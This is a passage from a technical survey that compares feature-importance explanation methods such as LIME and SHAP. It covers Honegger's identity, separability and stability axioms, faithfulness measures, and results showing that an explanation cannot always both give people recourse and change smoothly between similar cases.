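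He also ran each method repeatedly on the original ages with different random numbers, to measure how much the explanations varied when nothing else changed. The table shows the median change in the importance of age after binning, divided by this variation. A value above 1 means that binning changed the importance more than a repeated run typically would.

| Bins | SHAP, equal widths | SHAP, equal groups | LIME, equal widths | LIME, equal groups |
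|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.43 | 17.02 | 3.23 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 9.06 | 9.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 3.43 | 2.38 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

SHAP's changes exceeded its noise in all six settings, but LIME's did only with three bins. Without the noise measurement, readers could have mistaken every change in LIME's numbers for an effect of binning. Values below 1 show only that the effect of binning was smaller than the usual variation between runs, not that there was no effect, because Patel used the same random numbers before and after binning but different ones to measure the noise.

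The ratio of 59 exaggerates the size of the change because SHAP's noise was tiny. The median change was 0.0215, about two percentage points of probability. LIME's ratios are lower partly because LIME was noisier. But when Patel converted the importances to shares of each explanation's total, SHAP's response to binning was still 3 to 14 times as large as LIME's.

Depending on the bins, the predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people. Between 45% and 94% kept the same class but had a change in SHAP's importance for age that was larger than 95% of the changes due to noise.

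This doesn't prove that SHAP violates the stability axiom. Patel shows that, for Kernel SHAP, binning ages before they enter a fixed model is equivalent to binning the ages of both the person and the background data, then explaining that model. With three bins of equal width, everyone under about 41 gets an age of 29.2, so SHAP explains a 20-year-old as if they were 29. With three bins of either kind, the average age shifts by 6.4 years. The cases are therefore not always very similar, and some of the change in the explanations may be correct.

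Completeness may also make SHAP respond more strongly than LIME. SHAP's feature values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, so any change in that gap has to be divided among the features. LIME's regression can absorb a change in the overall level through its intercept, which is not part of the explanation. Consistent with this, changes in SHAP's importance for age had a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.76 with changes in predicted probability, compared with about 0.1 for LIME. Patel's experiment can't separate this effect from the others.

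The order of the features was much more stable than their importance scores. The median rank correlation between the orders before and after binning was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the top three features were typically the same. A loan officer who reads only the top three features would usually see no change, but one who tells an applicant how much their age counted could give a different figure because someone had binned the data.

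## How do LIME, SHAP and other methods score on the three axioms?

In Honegger's experiments, SHAP did better than LIME on almost every measure. Later comparisons support that ranking for identity, provided the software calculates Shapley values exactly. If it has to estimate them by sampling, or if the test concerns separability or stability, which method does better depends on the model, the number of features and how the researchers count.

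### Honegger's experiments

Honegger compared LIME and SHAP on two public datasets. One contains the sale prices of more than 21,000 homes in King County, which includes Seattle, from May 2014 to May 2015, along with sixteen features of each home, such as living area, latitude and year of construction. He trained XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, with 100 trees up to five splits deep. On homes held out from training, the model accounted for 89% of the variation in prices. Its root-mean-square error was about $120,000, against an average price of $541,000. He explained the predictions for all 5,355 homes in the test set.

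The other dataset contains hourly readings from 100 machines over a year, about 873,000 rows. Its 19 features include voltage, vibration, recent error messages and the machine's age. The models predict either no failure or one of four types of failure. Honegger trained XGBoost again, with trees up to three splits deep, and a neural network with two hidden layers. A third model, a recurrent network that processes 24 hours of measurements in sequence, predicted failures best, but he left it out of the comparison because explanation methods were too difficult to apply to it.

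He used Tree SHAP, the fast algorithm for trees, for the XGBoost models and the much slower Kernel SHAP for the neural network. He therefore explained the network's predictions for a random sample of 5,456 records instead of the full test set of 218,115. Even so, the work took more than two weeks on three virtual machines.

| Test | Measure | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,355 homes, XGBoost | Identity satisfied | 0% | 100% |
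| | Separability violations, among 28,670,670 pairs | 134 | 28 |
| | Mean rank correlation (stability) | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| | Homes violating stability | 4 | 0 |
| 218,115 machine records, XGBoost | Identity satisfied | 0% | 100% |
| | Duplicate explanations | 22,163 (10.2%) | 312 (0.14%) |
| | Records violating stability | 164 (0.08%) | 316 (0.14%) |
| 5,456 machine records, neural network | Identity satisfied | 0% | 100% |
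| | Duplicate explanations | 0 | 0 |
| | Records violating stability | 26 (0.48%) | 2 (0.04%) |

Honegger reports a duplicate rate of more than 11% for LIME on the machine data. He divided the 22,163 duplicates by the number of records without a duplicate. Dividing by all 218,115 records gives 10.2%.

### Two ways of counting duplicates

The housing test counts every pair of homes twice, once in each order, so the total is 5,355 × 5,354 = 28,670,670. LIME's 134 violations are 67 pairs of homes with the same explanation, and SHAP's 28 are 14 pairs. The machine test counts single explanations instead.

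The counting method makes a large difference to the percentages. The 67 pairs involve at most 134 homes, or 2.5% of the test set, and the 14 pairs involve at most 28 homes, or 0.5%. If homes were counted individually, as the machine records were, LIME would satisfy separability for at least 97.5% of them, not 99.9995%. LIME did worse on the machines than on the homes by individual count. But if each of its 22,163 duplicates on the machine data matched just one other record, its score in ordered pairs would be about 99.99995%, better than its score on the homes.

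The number of cases matters too. Honegger noticed that both methods produced duplicates on the large set of machine records but not on the small one, and suggested that duplicates become more common as the number of explanations grows. This makes sense because each additional record is another chance of a match. The small set was about a fortieth the size of the large one, so the chance of a record and its match both being in it was only about 1 in 1,600. At the rates for XGBoost, the expected number of duplicates in the small set is about 14 for LIME and 0.2 for SHAP. Sample size is therefore enough to explain why SHAP had none, but probably not why LIME had none, so the switch from trees to a neural network may have mattered as well.

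### Where did the duplicates come from?

Honegger reports that LIME never gave the same record the same explanation twice, yet gave thousands of different records explanations that matched exactly. This is odd for a random method, and the thesis does not explain how it could happen.

Binning may be part of the answer. LIME sorts readings into quartiles by default, as Patel points out, and its regression cannot distinguish two machines whose readings fall into the same quartiles. But fresh random draws should still have given them slightly different coefficients, so something else must have removed the noise. The software may have reused the same random numbers for different records, or Honegger may have rounded the importances before comparing them. Rounding would have the greatest effect on machines that are running normally, if their importances are all close to zero. These are guesses,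 and the thesis contains no test to decide between them.

SHAP's duplicates are easier to account for, because Tree SHAP gives the same explanation to cases that fall on the same side of every split. This probably explains the 14 pairs of homes and the 312 machine records, although Honegger did not examine the matching cases. The lack of duplicates with the neural network is only weak evidence for this, because we would expect none from the trees either in such a small sample. Checking whether the matching homes end up in the same leaf of all 100 trees would test it directly.

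### Why did sampled SHAP repeat itself exactly?

SHAP's perfect identity scores with XGBoost are expected, because Tree SHAP calculates its values without random sampling, which Kernel SHAP normally needs.

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) report in *To trust or not to trust an explanation* that the official Kernel SHAP software examines at most 2F + 2¹¹ sets of features for a model with F features, unless the user chooses another number. With 11 features, the limit is 2,070, so the software can examine all 2,048 possible sets. With 12 features, there are 4,096 sets and it has to sample. The machine data has 19 features, so by default Kernel SHAP would have examined 2,086 of 524,288 sets. Its explanations should have varied from run to run, but Honegger reports a perfect score on all 5,456 records.

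He gives no reason. He may have raised the limit so that Kernel SHAP examined every set of features. In one passage he describes SHAP as an exact method that generates all possible sets, and five minutes per explanation is a long time for 2,086 sets. But a large background dataset could also explain the time, and elsewhere in the thesis he writes that SHAP uses approximations.

The random numbers may also have been the same each time. Seldon's *shap wrappers*, the documentation for a software package built around Kernel SHAP, describes an option to fix the seed when Kernel SHAP starts in a separate process. There is no sign that Honegger used this package, but he could have fixed the seed another way. If he did, SHAP should have scored 0% on identity, like LIME, because by his own rule a method violates identity if it needs a fixed seed to repeat its results.

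Or he may not have run the test on every record. His procedure for large datasets lets the user check identity on a few cases or from the method's documentation alone. If he treated SHAP as exact, he could have entered 100% without explaining each record twice. Either way, the score is not evidence that sampled SHAP gives the same record the same explanation each time.

### The common class hides the rare ones

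On the machine data with XGBoost, LIME violated stability 164 times and SHAP 316 times. This is the only measure in the table on which LIME did better than SHAP. Honegger looked at each class separately and found that the total was misleading.

For records without a failure, the overlap between the class and its cluster of explanations was 0.9998 for LIME and 0.9993 for SHAP. Such records are hundreds of times as common as any type of failure, so this tiny difference gave LIME the higher total. But SHAP had the higher overlap for all four types of failure. Averaging the five classes equally gives 0.976 for SHAP and 0.947 for LIME.

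The gap was much wider with the neural network. Honegger first tried hierarchical clustering with single linkage, the algorithm he preferred in theory. It left four explanations in clusters of their own and put all the others in a fifth cluster. He replaced single linkage with Ward's method, which merges groups so that the explanations within each cluster vary as little as possible, and also ran K-means as a check. SHAP's overlaps were the same with both algorithms and averaged 0.994. LIME's averaged 0.878 with K-means and 0.757 with Ward's method. For one type of failure, LIME's overlap was 0.94 with K-means and 0.53 with Ward's method.

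None of this shows in LIME's overall score of 99.5%. Engineers mostly want explanations when the model predicts a failure, so the scores for the rare classes are more useful. They are also less precise, because a sample of 5,456 records probably contained at most a few dozen failures of each type, so moving a handful of explanations to another cluster would change the overlap considerably.

### Healthcare data: last on identity, first on separability

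Two studies applied Honegger's axioms to medical predictions. *Interpretability in healthcare a comparative study of local machine learning interpretability techniques* (Elshawi, Sherif and colleagues, 2019) compared LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which explains a prediction with a rule instead of feature importances. LIME had the lowest identity score and the highest separability score on every dataset.

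The same team added three more methods in *Interpretability in healthcare* (ElShawi, Sherif and colleagues, 2021), which tested LIME, SHAP, Anchors, LORE, ILIME and MAPLE. LIME again came last on identity and first on separability throughout. MAPLE had the best identity scores, which is consistent with its design, since it fits its local linear model to real training cases instead of drawing new artificial ones for each explanation.

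Noise makes a method fail identity and pass separability, so it may explain both of LIME's results. Anchors is at a disadvantage on separability because one rule can cover many patients, who then all share an explanation.

The healthcare results contradict Honegger's on separability. In his tests with XGBoost, LIME produced almost five times as many duplicates as SHAP on the homes and 71 times as many on the machines. If LIME's noise had reached the explanations he compared, he should have found almost no duplicates. The healthcare results are what we would expect from LIME's design, which is another reason to suspect that rounding or repeated random numbers affected his count.

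The two healthcare studies also measured qualities that the axioms don't cover, and no method was best on all of them. SHAP was the fastest on average in both studies. This matches Honegger's experience with trees but not with the neural network, where SHAP took minutes and LIME took seconds. Participants were better at detecting a biased model with SHAP and, in the larger comparison, with MAPLE. Anchors scored highest for trust on every dataset.

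### Repeated runs when SHAP has to sample

Honegger's exact-match test cannot show whether sampled SHAP is steadier than LIME, so other researchers have measured how much repeated explanations differ. SHAP mostly did better in the 50-run comparison by Conti and colleagues, but results from other such tests are more mixed.

Amparore and colleagues developed LEAF, a toolkit for evaluating explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP. One of its measures, reiteration similarity, is the average Jaccard similarity between the feature lists from every pair of runs. Its best value is 1, and two lists of four features with three in common score 3/5 = 0.6. Zafar and Khan tested DLIME with the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard similarity. Reiteration similarity ignores the size and order of the importances, so it is less strict than requiring an exact match.

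Amparore and colleagues explained 100 cases 50 times each, for six types of model on four datasets. One dataset, about drug use, had only ten features, so Kernel SHAP could go through all 1,024 sets of features, and its explanations were perfectly repeatable. The other datasets had 15, 30 and 279 features, so SHAP had to sample, and its lists of features changed between runs. SHAP was still slightly more repeatable than LIME on average, but both methods had cases where the lists varied badly. Neural networks and support vector machines were the hardest models to explain consistently. The researchers concluded that SHAP "is not more stable than LIME in the general case".

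They also tried networks of different sizes on the heart-risk data. Explanations tended to become less repeatable as the network became more complex, though the pattern was irregular and some simple networks also had unstable explanations. Explanations were about as repeatable for misclassified cases as for correctly classified ones.

One example from the drug-use data shows how little the similarity score covers. A random forest gave a person a probability of 0.72 of being a frequent caffeine user. SHAP gave the same four features in all 50 runs, while LIME's list changed. But on artificial cases near this person, LIME's linear model matched the forest better than the one derived from SHAP, with a fidelity of 0.76 against 0.38. Amparore and colleagues warn that this kind of fidelity favours LIME, because LIME fits its model to the same kind of artificial cases.

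Patel's census experiment compares SHAP and LIME on 12 features, just above the point where the software starts to sample. When he repeated explanations on unchanged data, the order of the features had a median rank correlation between runs of 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of the whole explanation varied 5.1 times as much with LIME as with SHAP. With either method, the top three features were typically the same in every run.

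However, SHAP used 60,000 predictions for each explanation, while LIME used 5,000. SHAP examined 1,500 sets of features and filled in the missing values for each from 40 background rows. Patel says he did not give the methods equal budgets. If LIME's noise falls with the square root of its sample size, twelve times as many artificial cases would cut it by a factor of about 3.5, leaving LIME only about 1.5 times as noisy as SHAP.

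### A test with hundreds of event types

The broadest recent comparison is in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026). Process monitors use the events so far to predict how an ongoing process, such as a patient's treatment, will turn out. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler trained a neural network and an XGBoost model on each of 22 datasets. They chose ten correctly predicted cases per dataset and ran every explanation method ten times on each case with different seeds.

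They added a case's events one at a time, most important first, until those events determined the prediction, meaning that every case in the data with those events got the same prediction. They then measured how similar these sets of events were across the ten runs, rather than comparing the importances directly. Like reiteration similarity, this is a relaxed version of the identity test.

SHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets, even with settings meant to reduce its memory use. On the other ten, SHAP was more stable than LIME on five with the neural network and on six with XGBoost. In total, SHAP was more stable in 11 of the 20 comparisons and LIME in 9.

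Splitting the datasets by number of event types makes the results look less like a tie. Seven of the ten datasets have between 10 and 26 event types, and the other three have between 319 and 396. The following figures are the averages of the published scores for each group.

| Types of event | Model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 26 | Neural network | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 10 to 26 | XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.84 |
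| 319 to 396 | Neural network | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 319 to 396 | XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.90 |

SHAP was steadier than LIME when there were few event types, but LIME was steadier when there were hundreds. A likely reason is that the models receive events as rows of yes-or-no inputs, which grow with the number of event types, so Kernel SHAP can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of inputs. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, though, and SHAP did better than LIME on one of them with XGBoost.

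LIME's score of 0.80 with the neural network is also weak evidence of consistency, because its explanations were so large. On those three datasets, they needed 76% to 89% of the events in a case, whereas SHAP's needed 11% to 20%. Two sets that each contain 80% of a case's events would share about 80% of their events even if picked at random. With XGBoost, LIME's explanations needed only 17% to 34% of the events and still scored between 0.85 and 0.94, so their size doesn't explain the consistency there.

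Yaacov and colleagues designed the test to evaluate their own method, AC4PM. AC4PM generates plausible alternative versions of a case and gives an event more importance if changing it, alone or with few others, changes the prediction. With the neural network, AC4PM had the highest stability on 13 of the 22 datasets. With XGBoost, it led on seven and tied with SHAP on one, while LIME led on nine.

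LIME's stability also depended heavily on the model. Across datasets, the rank correlation between its stability scores with the neural network and with XGBoost was only 0.43, compared with 0.88 for AC4PM. With the neural network, LIME tended to be less stable on datasets with longer cases (rank correlation −0.66), but this relationship was weak with XGBoost.

### Are SHAP's explanations more alike for similar cases?

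Honegger's housing test is still the best evidence in favour of SHAP on the stability axiom. The rank correlations for individual homes ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 for SHAP, with a median of 0.72, and from −0.01 to 0.80 for LIME, with a median of 0.50. Some of this gap may come from LIME's run-to-run noise. Random changes in the importances alter the distances between explanations, which weakens their correlation with the distances between homes, even if LIME's explanations are, on average, similar for similar homes.

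Measures based only on small changes to a case have given the opposite ranking. *T-Explainer* (2024) introduces a gradient-based explanation method and compares it with others on relative input stability, a measure from Agarwal and colleagues in which lower values are better. In a test of neural networks on real-world data, only LIME, integrated gradients and the new method had average values below ten, so SHAP scored worse than LIME. The 2026 evaluation of metrics for tabular data, mentioned earlier, supports the same ranking.

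These results don't necessarily conflict with Honegger's. His rank correlation covers every home in the test set, including very different ones, while relative input stability measures the worst change among close neighbours. The models also differed: Honegger explained house prices predicted by a tree ensemble, and *T-Explainer* covers neural networks.

In theory, too, SHAP's ranking should depend on the model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes its own axioms for reliable explanations and argues that SHAP's stability comes entirely from the function that gives the expected prediction for each set of known features. Even exact Shapley values violate one of these axioms, which concerns nearly redundant features. SHAP can satisfy three others only if the model is smooth, the background data has a continuous distribution and the conditional expectations are stable. Two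 of Honegger's three tests, including the one on house prices, used XGBoost models, which do not meet these conditions because their predictions jump at every split.

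## Does satisfying all three axioms make an explanation good?

No axiom follows from the other two, so each is worth testing separately. Three artificial methods show this, because each violates a different axiom and satisfies the other two. In all the examples, the weather feature is 1 for sunshine and 0 for rain, and every house was sold in sunshine.

A method that returns the feature importances (1, 2, 3) for every house violates separability, because different houses get the same explanation. It satisfies identity and stability, because identical houses get identical explanations and similar houses get similar ones.

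A method that scrambles the features violates only stability. Suppose it writes house A's size of 120 as 1,200 tenths, multiplies by 7,919, divides by 10,007 and keeps the remainder, 6,157. It treats the other features the same way. The same house always gets the same explanation, and because 10,007 is prime, no two sizes below 1,000 give the same remainder, so different houses get different explanations. But a house of size 120.1 gets 4,069, so two almost identical houses get very different numbers.

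A method that returns the features themselves with tiny random errors violates only identity. House A might get (120.001, 6.999, 1.001) on one request and (119.998, 7.001, 1.000) on the next. Different houses will almost never get the same vector, and similar houses will get similar vectors.

This independence depends partly on how one measures stability. The rank correlation is undefined for the constant method, so that method can't pass Honegger's version of the stability test for predicted numbers. A method that returns the features rounded to whole numbers works instead. It gives houses of size 120 and 120.1 the same explanation, but its rank correlations stay close to 1 if the houses vary widely. Measuring stability with a Lipschitz limit makes identity redundant. If an explanation can change by at most L times the distance between two cases, it can't change at all between two requests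 for the same case.

### A perfect score for copying the input

Without the random errors, the copying method satisfies all three axioms. It returns (120, 7, 1) for house A every time, no two different houses share a vector, and similar houses get similar vectors. If we measure distance on the features alone, two houses are exactly as far apart as their vectors, so the rank correlation is 1 for every house. On Honegger's housing data, copying would have scored better than SHAP on both separability and stability.

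Yet the copy contains no information about the model. If the model priced houses by the weather alone, house A would still get (120, 7, 1). The repaired separability axiom doesn't exclude the copy either, because it only requires some explanations to differ, and houses with different features always get different copies. The dummy property excludes it because the unused weather feature gets 1 instead of 0, and completeness excludes it because the numbers add up to 128 instead of 80.

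The copy can fail the clustering version of stability, which takes the predicted class into account. For example, a bank might flag a card payment if it comes from abroad while the card's owner is at home, or from home while the owner is abroad. If 1 means abroad and 0 means home, with the payment listed first, the flagged payments are (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are 1.41 apart, but each is 1 away from the ordinary payments (0, 0) and (1, 1), so single linkage puts flagged and ordinary payments in the same cluster.

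SHAP does better here. If the features are independent and each is 1 half the time, every flagged payment gets (0.25, 0.25) and every ordinary one gets (−0.25, −0.25). These explanations form two perfect clusters, but SHAP violates separability, which the copy satisfies.

A small change lets the copy pass the clustering test. If the method adds 10 to both numbers whenever the bank flags a payment, the flagged payments get (11, 10) and (10, 11), far from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The method now satisfies all three axioms for classification too. It uses the model's decision, but its numbers still don't show how the two features led to it.

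### Do high scores mean accurate explanations?

Honegger's axioms don't rule out explanations that have no connection to the prediction, since the copy has none and satisfies all three. He points out in his introduction that it is trivial to produce an easily understood explanation with no connection to the data or the prediction. Yet he writes that high scores in his framework indicate higher accuracy as well as better interpretability. Even if he were right that a method that violates identity can't be accurate, a method that satisfies it could still be inaccurate.

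The copy also shows that Carvalho and colleagues are wrong to list identity and separability under fidelity. It satisfies both axioms but has no actual connection to the model's prediction. They call that connection accuracy, a goal they consider similar to fidelity, and write that an explanation is useless without it.

Honegger could be defended on the grounds that he offered the axioms as necessary conditions, not sufficient ones. The copy would then not count against them, because a method can pass a necessary test and still be unacceptable. But the scores couldn't support his conclusion that SHAP's explanations are more accurate than LIME's, because a test that only screens out bad methods can't show which of the remaining ones is best.

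Separability, as worded, isn't even necessary for a good explanation, since different houses can rightly share an explanation under a decision tree that uses every feature. A method that gave every house in one cell of the tree its own explanation would score higher on separability by reporting differences that the model ignores.

### Measuring faithfulness

A test that catches the copy has to compare the explanation with what the model does. Bhatt and colleagues propose one such test, which they call faithfulness. They pick a set S of features, replace their values with baseline values such as averages, and record how much the prediction changes. The features with high importance should cause the large changes. Over many sets of the same size, faithfulness is the correlation between two quantities:

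faithfulness = corr( Σ g(f, x)ᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

The sum on the left is the total importance of the features in S, and the right side is the original prediction minus the prediction after the replacement. A perfect score is 1.

House E has size 80 and location 4, so its price is 440. Replacing its size with the average raises the price to 480, so the original price minus the new one is −40. Replacing its location raises the price to 460, a difference of −20, and replacing the weather changes nothing. House E's SHAP explanation is (−40, −20, 0), which matches these differences, so its faithfulness is 1. The copy returns (80, 4, 1), with a faithfulness of −0.88. For house A, the copy scores 0.54 and SHAP scores 1 again.

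This measure can also give a poor explanation a perfect score. Adding 1,000 to each of house E's importances raises the sums for all sets of the same size by the same amount, so the correlation doesn't change. The explanation (960, 980, 1000) also scores 1, although it makes the unused weather the most important feature. The score also depends on the choice of baseline. For a network trained on data from intensive-care patients, DeepLIFT scored 0.84 when Bhatt and colleagues replaced ten features with zeros, but 0.54 when they used averages.

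### Are more stable explanations more faithful?

Bhatt and colleagues measured faithfulness and sensitivity for six methods, using neural networks trained on three tabular datasets. The table gives their results, with average feature values as the baseline for faithfulness. Sensitivity is the average version of their measure, and a low value means a stable method. Shapley sampling is another way of estimating Shapley values.

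| Method | Census: sensitivity | Census: faithfulness | Iris flowers: sensitivity | Iris flowers: faithfulness | Intensive care: sensitivity | Intensive care: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.054 | 0.60 | 0.287 | 0.68 | 0.005 | 0.36 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.345 | 0.36 | 0.081 | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.050 | 0.53 | 0.066 | 0.16 | 0.028 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × input | 0.071 | 0.39 | 0.279 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.48 |
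| Integrated gradients | 0.017 | 0.33 | 0.462 | 0.57 | 0.015 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.074 | 0.43 | 0.820 | 0.48 | 0.111 | 0.54 |

The most stable method is not the most faithful one on any of the datasets. On the iris data, gradients are by far the most stable and the least faithful. On the intensive-care data, the same is true of SHAP.

The evidence for a trade-off between stability and faithfulness is weak. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between the two is 0.31 for the census data, −0.60 for the iris data and −0.77 for the intensive-care data. The intensive-care result comes from replacing ten features at a time, and the correlation becomes 0.58 with twenty. With only six methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of these does.

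The table does show that you can't infer faithfulness from a stability score. SHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same kind of quantity, and SHAP is more stable on both datasets, but it is more faithful than Shapley sampling on the census data and less faithful on the intensive-care data.

One can also design a method specifically for stability. Bhatt and colleagues' method, AVA, explains a case by averaging the SHAP explanations of its nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. This lowered the average sensitivity from 0.16 to 0.07 on the census data and from 0.47 to 0.31 on the intensive-care data. They didn't report AVA's faithfulness.

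AVA's averaging can distort an explanation, as it does for the model that prices houses at 400 up to size 100 and at 500 above it. For a house of size 99.9, SHAP gives size an importance of −50. Suppose the house's two nearest neighbours have sizes 99.8 and 100.1. AVA gives the closer one twice the weight of the other, so the importance of size becomes ⅔ × (−50) + ⅓ × 50 ≈ −17, which accounts for only a third of the gap. Bhatt and colleagues prove that AVA's numbers are Shapley values, but they are for a mixture of the neighbours' predictions.

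*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* separates the two qualities more sharply. It scores reliability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation under a small disturbance, such as noise in the input or one step forward in time. It scores usefulness by how well a linear model predicts the outcome from the features a method ranks highest. A constant explanation scored the maximum of 1 for reliability over time and about zero for usefulness. Gradients multiplied by the input scored only 0.21 for reliability but 0.87 for usefulness, where 1 is perfect prediction.

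The paper also argues that, among methods people would use in practice, the more reliable ones are more useful. In a test on Norwegian electricity demand, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP scored 0.61 to 0.72 for usefulness, while two general measures of statistical dependence scored about 0.4. The paper treats those two measures as unreliable here but elsewhere rates them almost perfectly reliable because their output hardly ever changes, so this comparison is weak evidence for its claim.

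### When explanations should show people what to change

Someone denied a loan may want to know what they could change to get a different decision. Researchers call a realistic change of this kind "recourse". Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) that no feature-importance method can always provide recourse and also always give explanations that change smoothly from case to case.

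They read an explanation as a direction in which to change the features. Suppose a person can change their features by a distance of at most δ. If some case within that distance would improve the prediction enough, the explanation has to point towards such a case. Its length doesn't matter, and if several directions work, any of them will do. If no case within that distance would improve the prediction enough, the explanation can be anything. A method that meets these requirements is called "recourse sensitive".

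The theorem applies to any definition of "enough" that depends only on the predictions before and after the change, provided that some change in the prediction would satisfy the person and an unchanged prediction would not. The features must also be able to vary over a distance greater than δ. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. A method is continuous if its explanations never jump between neighbouring cases.

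The simplest example is a model that predicts x² from one feature, x. Suppose a person wants to raise the prediction by at least 1 and can change x by up to 2 in either direction.

1. At x = −1, moving right gets the person to x = 1 at most, where the prediction is still 1. Moving left to −3 raises it to 9. The explanation must therefore be negative.
2. At x = 1, by the same reasoning, the explanation must be positive.
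3. Between −0.75 and 0.75, both directions work, so the explanation can be positive or negative, but not zero.
4. Everywhere to the left of this interval the explanation must be negative, and everywhere to the right it must be positive. A continuous explanation has to pass through zero somewhere inside it, where zero is not allowed.

A recourse-sensitive method must therefore change its advice abruptly at some point. For example, it could advise everyone below zero to move left and everyone else to move right. Two people at −0.01 and 0.01 would then get opposite advice, and both would be well advised. SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over noisy copies of the case, gives the explanation 2x, which changes smoothly but is zero at x = 0. This wrongly suggests that a person there can do nothing.

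Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem in a more practical setting, inspired by one author's failed attempts to upload a photo for a Dutch railway card. Their model accepts a photo if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected photo, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps. Following these maps would not have changed the contrast, but darkening the background would have been enough to get the photo accepted.

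One can object that SHAP's numbers were never meant as directions. An owner who followed house E's explanation, (−40, −20, 0), to raise the price would make the house smaller and move it to a worse location. SHAP therefore isn't recourse sensitive even for the simple house model, where recourse and smoothness don't conflict. The gradient there, (2, 20, 0), is the same for every house and always points towards a higher price. The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants one vector to be both a stable explanation and advice, but it doesn't show that SHAP's account of the current price is wrong.

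The theorem conflicts with the axiom as Honegger words it, which requires that two people who are almost the same get similar explanations. It doesn't affect his rank correlation, which can be positive even if explanations change abruptly.

Counterfactual explanations face the same difficulty. Suppose a model accepts every case outside a circle. From a point inside it, the shortest way out is straight away from the centre, so people on opposite sides of the centre need opposite advice, however close together they are. The advice jumps like this only where the nearest acceptable case isn't unique. Fokkema and colleagues warn against dismissing such points as rare, because everyone near one could find someone very similar with very different advice.

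They prove that the conflict disappears for a classifier if the acceptable cases form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between two acceptable cases never leaves the region. Each rejected case then has a single nearest acceptable one, which moves smoothly as the case changes. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding one squared feature can be enough to bring the conflict back. They also suggest returning all the useful directions at once. In the x² example, everyone near zero would learn that both directions work, and nobody's advice would flip. If a method can't have both qualities, they would give up smoothness, because recourse is meant to help the person who asks.

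### When two features carry the same information

Stability already conflicts with completeness where a prediction jumps. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* adds a conflict over redundant features. The paper proposes four axioms for a reliable method:

- Explanations change little when the input changes slightly.
- Merging two features that carry the same information leaves the explanation consistent.
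- Explanations change little when the model changes slightly, for example between two stages of training.
- The average explanation changes little when the distribution of the data shifts slightly.

The paper finds that SHAP fails the condition on redundant features and the one on shifts in the data. To define redundancy, it makes feature j a noisy copy of feature i:

xⱼ = α·xᵢ + √(1 − α²)·Z

Here Z is independent noise, and the copy becomes perfect as α approaches 1. The axiom compares the explanation of the original case, with the entry for feature j deleted, to the explanation of the case after merging the two features. The difference should vanish as α approaches 1.

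Suppose the house data contains the size column twice and the model multiplies each copy by 1 instead of multiplying one column by 2. House A's price doesn't change. SHAP now gives each copy an importance of 20. Deleting one entry leaves 20 for size, but merging the columns first gives it 40. The difference is 20 even though the copy is perfect, so SHAP fails.

This failure comes from deleting the second entry. Adding the two entries instead would give 40 by both routes, and SHAP would pass. Its equal split follows from symmetry and completeness, which many people consider the main reasons for using SHAP. However, a user who reads the entries one by one still has a real problem, because duplicating a column has halved the apparent importance of size.

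An appendix to the paper describes the goal differently, as giving both copies equal importance. SHAP's split of 20 and 20 meets that goal. But if the model multiplied one copy by 2 and ignored the other, the usual version of SHAP would give 40 and 0. The dummy property requires this result, even though it doesn't meet the appendix's goal.

The experiments in the paper are hard to interpret. The best method, MCIR, is the authors' own, and its Δ is zero by construction. SHAP had a lower Δ for redundancy than integrated gradients on all three datasets in the main comparison. One of SHAP's published values for changes in the model is −0.29, but an average of distances cannot be negative.

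Conflicts of this kind are common in work on explanations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists seven sets of axioms that no counterfactual method can satisfy together. For feature importances, Sarpong and Commey argue that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually a mistake. Their argument is reasonable for SHAP and integrated gradients, which satisfy well-understood requirements about the model, but it would be a poor defence of the copy, whose numbers are the same for every model.

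### Do people share the intuition behind the axioms?

Honegger says his axioms rest on human intuition, but he concedes that fully confirming the framework would require a test on people, which he thinks might also reveal further axioms. He didn't run one, and relies instead on agreement with Lundberg and Lee's user study. He compared only two methods, so a random choice between them would have agreed with that study half the time.

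A study in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) provides some direct evidence on how people react to inconsistent explanations. Experts in learning science read pairs of explanations about individual students. The study attributed the same pairs either to two highly accurate models or to two human teaching assistants. When the two explanations about a student differed considerably, trust in the models dropped, but trust in the assistants stayed the same.

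This partly supports Honegger, since inconsistent explanations did reduce trust in the models. But the experts accepted the same disagreement from humans, so their expectations depended on who was explaining. The study also compared explanations from two different models, whereas the identity axiom concerns one method explaining the same prediction twice. And one of the two explanations contained more reasons the experts could act on, which may have affected their trust.

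The experts sometimes still used an explanation after losing trust, basing an intervention on a model's reasoning without particularly trusting the model. A trust rating alone may therefore understate the influence of an inconsistent explanation.

There is only indirect evidence on whether people trust consistent explanations more than they should. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts that explain a model's predictions, with and without accompanying text written by a language model. The text raised average trust from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, and perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96. Both ratings can rise whether or not the explanation is right.

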